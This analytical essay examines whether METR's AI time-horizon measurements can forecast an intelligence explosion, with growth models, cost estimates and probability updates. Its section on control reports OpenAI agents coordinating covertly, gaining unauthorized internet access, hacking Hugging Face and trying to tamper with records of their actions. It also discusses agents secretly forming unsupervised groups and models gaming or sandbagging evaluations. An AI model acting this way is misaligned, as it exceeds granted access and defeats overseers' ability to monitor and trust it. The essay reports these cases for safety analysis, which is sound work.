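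In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it had plausibly already crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's complaint is stronger as a point about disclosure, because the public would have learned more from "roughly 2" than from "not yet 2".

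In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic already had. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

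Under the policy, expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold, so Anthropic could accept that it has been met without accepting METR's measurement. The company and its evaluator therefore still differ on whether AI has already doubled the pace. They may also be using different baselines, since the policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered, while METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period included a slow stretch, a company could double its average pace without doubling its fastest sustained pace.

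Kwa had criticized the threshold in July for triggering late. If research depends on compute as much as Greenblatt's exponents imply, labor uplift must reach about 3.5 before it doubles the speed of software research. Kwa thinks that basically requires AI to do more than 90% of the coding. The threshold also excludes growth in compute. If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would be going about five times as fast by the time AI's contribution alone amounted to a doubling.

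### What companies could report

Much of this uncertainty comes from missing data that the companies have or could collect. Alan Chan and other researchers want them to track how research spending divides between people and compute, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert human control. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether people can still oversee the work. Cunningham and colleagues have a list of their own, aimed at the strength of the feedback loop:

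| Indicator | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, and the training compute of models since 2024 | How fast software is improving |
| Spending on staff, data, experiments and running agents | How fast research effort is growing, and what it consists of |
| Staff numbers by seniority and by role | How much of the growth comes from hiring |
| Compute for experiments, by field and over time | Whether automated researchers are waiting for chips |
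| The share of technical advances that AI produced | How much AI contributes to progress, as opposed to code |

The last of these would avoid the main weakness of counting lines of code, but someone would have to decide what counts as an advance and who gets credit when a person and an agent worked on it together. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running agents, even though agents are the source of the new labor.

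Surveys would be easy to improve. METR recommends larger samples, different framing and finer answer options. Companies are unlikely to publish their estimates of algorithmic progress, and Anthropic had METR redact its own, but they could share these figures with outside auditors or a few government officials. They could also report the date on which each new model became available to most of their staff, which would reveal much less. METR needed these dates to put Anthropic's unreleased models on a timeline.

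## Deciding what a task-length figure leaves open

An intelligence explosion ends in loss of control only if AI can do the research, the feedback loop keeps accelerating, and people fail to keep the resulting systems in check. A longer time horizon is evidence that AI can do the research. Even if METR measured the horizon perfectly and it carried over fully to real research, it would not show whether progress accelerates or whether people stay in control.

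### Two companies with the same time horizon

Two hypothetical companies have just automated all their research, using agents with the same time horizon. Both need 4.5 months for the next doubling of software quality. They differ only in λ, the exponent in the growth model for how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. λ is 1.4 for Company A and 0.7 for Company B, perhaps because B's agents duplicate more of one another's work. β is 1.0 for both, so improvements get harder to find at the same rate.

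At Company A, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before (2^−0.4). At Company B, each takes 23% longer (2^0.3):

| Doubling | Months it takes at A | Months since automation at A | Months it takes at B | Months since automation at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 16.9 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 25.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 13.9 | 10.3 | 35.6 |

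After five doublings, A's software is improving four times as fast as it was at the start, while B's is improving about a third as fast as it was at the start. But both companies' software is now 32 times better. If time horizons depend on software quality, the two companies' agents would have equal time horizons after every doubling, though they would reach them on different dates.

No time horizon measured at the start could therefore distinguish the companies. Later measurements might, but the gap opens slowly, and a company that bought more chips could also pull ahead. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) makes a related point about stronger evidence: even if AI systems demonstrably got better at improving AI over a few generations, the acceleration would not necessarily last.

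### What an automated researcher costs

A time horizon also doesn't measure how many agents a company can afford to run. On the AXRP podcast, David Rein of METR said its agents could use about 8 million tokens per task. For the longer tasks of 2025, this cost at most a tenth as much as paying a person, but he expected very long tasks to become expensive. If an agent could finish a month-long project but cost more than a person, the time horizon would rise without the company gaining a cheaper workforce.

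Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, separately from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. In this model, an explosion with a fixed stock of chips requires both to improve fast enough. The same compute has to cover more tasks if only capability improves, while efficiency gains alone eventually leave research limited by how fast people do the tasks that AI can't.

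Tadepalli uses METR's doubling time only to estimate how fast capability is improving. Tadepalli's central estimate is that capability has been improving at about 3.5 times the rate an explosion requires, but efficiency at only 1.07 times. Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in published evidence. Both capability and efficiency improved fast enough for an explosion in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not, so there was no explosion despite rapid growth in time horizons.

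Knowing the exact growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, but knowing that of time horizons would remove almost none. This is partly because time horizons already grow much faster than the model requires. At the central values, their doubling time would have to lengthen from 4.3 months to about 15 before the capability condition failed. A slowdown that large would be important, and METR's chart could show it.

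Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out compute for experiments, and it treats superhuman research judgment as just another efficiency gain. But the contrast between the two growth rates is a good reason to put more effort into measuring what AI work costs.

### Whether people stay in control

METR studies control with different evidence. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its first Frontier Risk Report examined the capabilities, alignment and monitoring of the most advanced models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged it plausible that agents working inside these companies could secretly set up a small group of agents without human oversight, and that they had a motive to do so. Task length is relevant to whether agents could do this, but it can't show whether they have a motive or whether the company's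 monitoring would catch them.

Chan and colleagues describe an incident that shows how much a capability score can miss. OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, coordinated through it and gained unauthorized access to the internet. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. METR's time-horizon test runs each attempt separately, so it could not have shown that a large group of agents would cooperate this way.

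### No known threshold

Rein called it an open question which time horizon would mark the start of an explosion. He had suggested 40 hours as a rough level for greater concern, but said he would have been more confident in it before METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down. The result made him wonder whether people's ability to specify tasks clearly might limit the gains from AI.

The best models can now do tasks of about 40 hours, and Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. That fits Rein's expectation that such agents could speed up research quite a bit. But a doubled pace is far from compressing years of progress into months, and one company's experience doesn't show what would happen if models could do tasks of 80 or 400 hours.

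There may be no fixed level of capability at which the self-improvement loop starts to amplify itself. In Burtsev's model, amplification depends on the whole research process, including testing and deployment, so it can start at any level of capability. At first it is so weak that it looks like ordinary progress.

Companies could also cross the threshold together without any of them crossing it alone. Suppose that each improvement at one of two similar companies leads to 0.7 times as much improvement there in the next round, and 0.4 times as much at the other company through published research, shared tools and people who change jobs. Each company's loop would fade on its own, but across both companies each round would produce 1.1 times as much improvement as the last, so the industry's loop would sustain itself. Testing either company's agents would not measure the effect of one company's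 improvements on the other.

Setting a very high threshold does not solve the problem either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates when time horizons would reach 125 years. The 95% range is June 2031 to October 2033 if growth is steadily exponential, and July 2028 to March 2032 if it follows an upward-bending curve that fits the existing data equally well.

### From task length to the share of work

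Even if we knew what share of research AI must do for an explosion to start, converting task length into that share would be hard. In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures are probably more complicated. Suppose a job used to require eight interventions of 15 minutes each and now requires four of 25 minutes. Human time falls by only a sixth, from 120 minutes to 100.

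Tadepalli's model implies much larger gains. Its central estimate is that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If AI does half of the research now, it would do 80% after one doubling and 92% after two. The estimate assumes that an agent's success depends only on a task's length, but agents are weaker at work that requires judgment.

It also uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how research work is distributed between short and long tasks. METR chose those tasks to test AI models, not to represent a company's workload. Across the model's range for this distribution, each doubling could automate from 30% to 73% of the remaining work.

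Kwa would rather observe people at work. To convert time horizons into a research speedup, he would need to know how long people spend prompting agents, waiting for them, checking their output and writing code themselves. He would also need to know how those times change with task length and the agent's time horizon. He could get these data from screen recordings or logs from coding software, but not from METR's success rates.

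### Fast progress with short tasks, slow progress with long ones

AI development can accelerate before agents are able to finish whole projects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review the work while AI writes the code, and one person can direct many agents at once. In its May review, METR criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

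Agents that can do only short tasks can still get more work done than agents that can do long ones, if the short tasks take much less time to assign and check. As a simplified example, suppose an engineer needs ten minutes to assign and check a two-hour task, and agents succeed half the time. In an eight-hour day, the engineer can handle 48 tasks and get 24 completed on average, which is 48 hours of work. Another engineer has agents that succeed half the time at 16-hour tasks, but needs four hours to assign and check each one. That engineer can handle two tasks a day and get one completed on average, which is 16 hours of work.

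The agents with the shorter time horizon produce three times as much because their work is easier to check. This advantage disappears if the engineers can't split the research into independent two-hour pieces. The comparison also shows why a company's progress might speed up well before its agents can work on long projects.

Agents with very long time horizons might also fail to start an explosion. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implies that a shortage of large experiments would stop the loop no matter how capable the researchers were. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham say the most uncertain link in the loop is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data or compute and AI skills that are too specific to research. They don't find the evidence for any of these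 overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A trend from different conditions

Time horizons grew while developers kept adding compute, but in a software-driven explosion they would not be adding it. Tadepalli adopts an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons. If compute stopped growing and software kept contributing at the same rate, a doubling time of 4.3 months would lengthen to about 9.3 months. Tadepalli's range for software's share, 31% to 71%, gives a doubling time between 6 and 14 months.

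Software progress would speed up during an intelligence explosion. The old trend includes the effect of new chips, which would make a forecast too fast, but it leaves out most of the acceleration, which would make the forecast too slow. Extrapolating the trend can't show which error would be larger.

METR would also struggle to keep up, since it needs at least a week or two to test each model. Rein raised the more serious problem that, if progress were very fast, a system might understand exactly how its developers were evaluating it. If its goals also differed from theirs, it could easily game the test, so a low score would not be reassuring.

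### When the measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. METR's chart is an attractive target because investors and journalists watch it. The original set had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, and METR had published short descriptions of the HCAST tasks. A developer could have bought training problems on the same topics and noticeably lengthened its model's time horizon with one or two extra successes.

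There is no evidence that any developer has deliberately targeted METR's chart, but developers can distort it without trying to, because they already train models on similar tasks. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* suggests that companies pay for better benchmarks because benchmarks are useful for training.

Using the measure in regulation could give developers a reason to want low scores. If a government restricted models above a certain time horizon, a developer might train its models to do worse on tasks that resemble the test. Errors would then be harder to interpret, because a company might want a high score for one model to impress investors and a low score for another to avoid restrictions.

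The long-run trend is much harder to fake than a single result. It covers models from competing developers over several years, and most of those models came out before METR published the measure in March 2025. Deliberate targeting can't explain the start of the faster trend either. Rein said that METR drew the first chart in December 2024, probably using only that year's models, and that it already showed a doubling time of four months. This is good evidence against deliberate gaming, but not against the effects of training on similar tasks, which companies had reasons to do before the chart existed.

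### Why an imperfect proxy can still help

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* also questions whether task length measures any single ability. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. The essay compares forecasting transformative AI from simple software tasks to predicting the moon landing from Paleolithic canoeing records.

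But the essay concedes that a proxy can be useful without measuring an underlying ability, as long as it varies with the thing people care about. Its example is Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract pattern puzzles that predicts performance on many tasks that look nothing like them.

A commenter on the essay treated METR's results in other fields as perhaps a 2:1 update in favor of the idea that time horizons work across different kinds of tasks, which would raise a probability from 50% to 67%. The same commenter thought one could learn approximately nothing from METR's work about how good AI would be at the most important abilities at any given time. Both judgments are reasonable. The results support the general method more than any particular date.

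A short time horizon for the best available AI system is strong evidence against full automation of AI research, while a long one is weaker evidence for it. Research projects often take weeks or months, and each result affects what to try next, so AI probably can't take over all the research without being able to complete long tasks. A company could divide a project among agents that each do short pieces, but something would have to plan the pieces and combine the results. If AI did that too, the whole system would be completing a long task, and testing it would show a long time horizon.

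Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Companies A and B look the same for the first four and a half months, but after about 14 months A is progressing four times as fast as it was at the start. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the possibility that such an acceleration would happen inside AI laboratories before it much affected the economy. Outsiders might then learn of it late, and legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build.

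Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare plans and activate them as evidence emerges. A rising time horizon is enough to justify drawing up an emergency plan or building the capacity to inspect companies. It is a poor trigger for stopping research, because a false alarm would delay the benefits of AI, and a government that waited for a particular number might act too late.

### How much one result should change an estimate

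In a made-up example, someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all AI research by the end of 2028. If it can, they give a 50% chance that progress will accelerate into an explosion, and if that happens, a 20% chance that people will lose control. The chance of all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 4%.

METR then reports a much longer time horizon than this person expected. They judge that such a result is twice as likely if AI will be able to do the research by 2028 as if it won't. The odds that it will were 2 to 3, so they become 4 to 3, or 57%. The other two probabilities should stay about the same, because the result contains little information about them. The mistake would be to double all three odds:

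| Claim | Before | After a careful update | After doubling all three odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all AI research by the end of 2028 | 40% | 57% | 57% |
| If so, there is an explosion | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| If so, people lose control | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| All three | 4% | 6% | 13% |

The careful update raises the chance of an intelligence explosion by this route from 20% to 29%. Even a result that made full automation certain would raise that chance only to 50%, and the chance of losing control only to 10%.

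A disappointing result could justify a larger change. Suppose the best agents could not do tasks longer than two hours, and that this result was ten times as likely if full automation would not arrive by 2028 as if it would. The odds of full automation by 2028 would fall from 2:3 to 2:30, or about 6%, and the chance of an explosion by this route would fall from 20% to 3%. Part of that drop would be a mistake if the person also thought an explosion could begin while humans still directed the agents.

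Only the unexpected part of a result should change the estimate. Someone who already expects time horizons to double every 3.6 months has no reason to become more worried each time METR confirms it. Ajeya Cotra had better reason to revise her software forecasts in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence), because AI had exceeded them within weeks.
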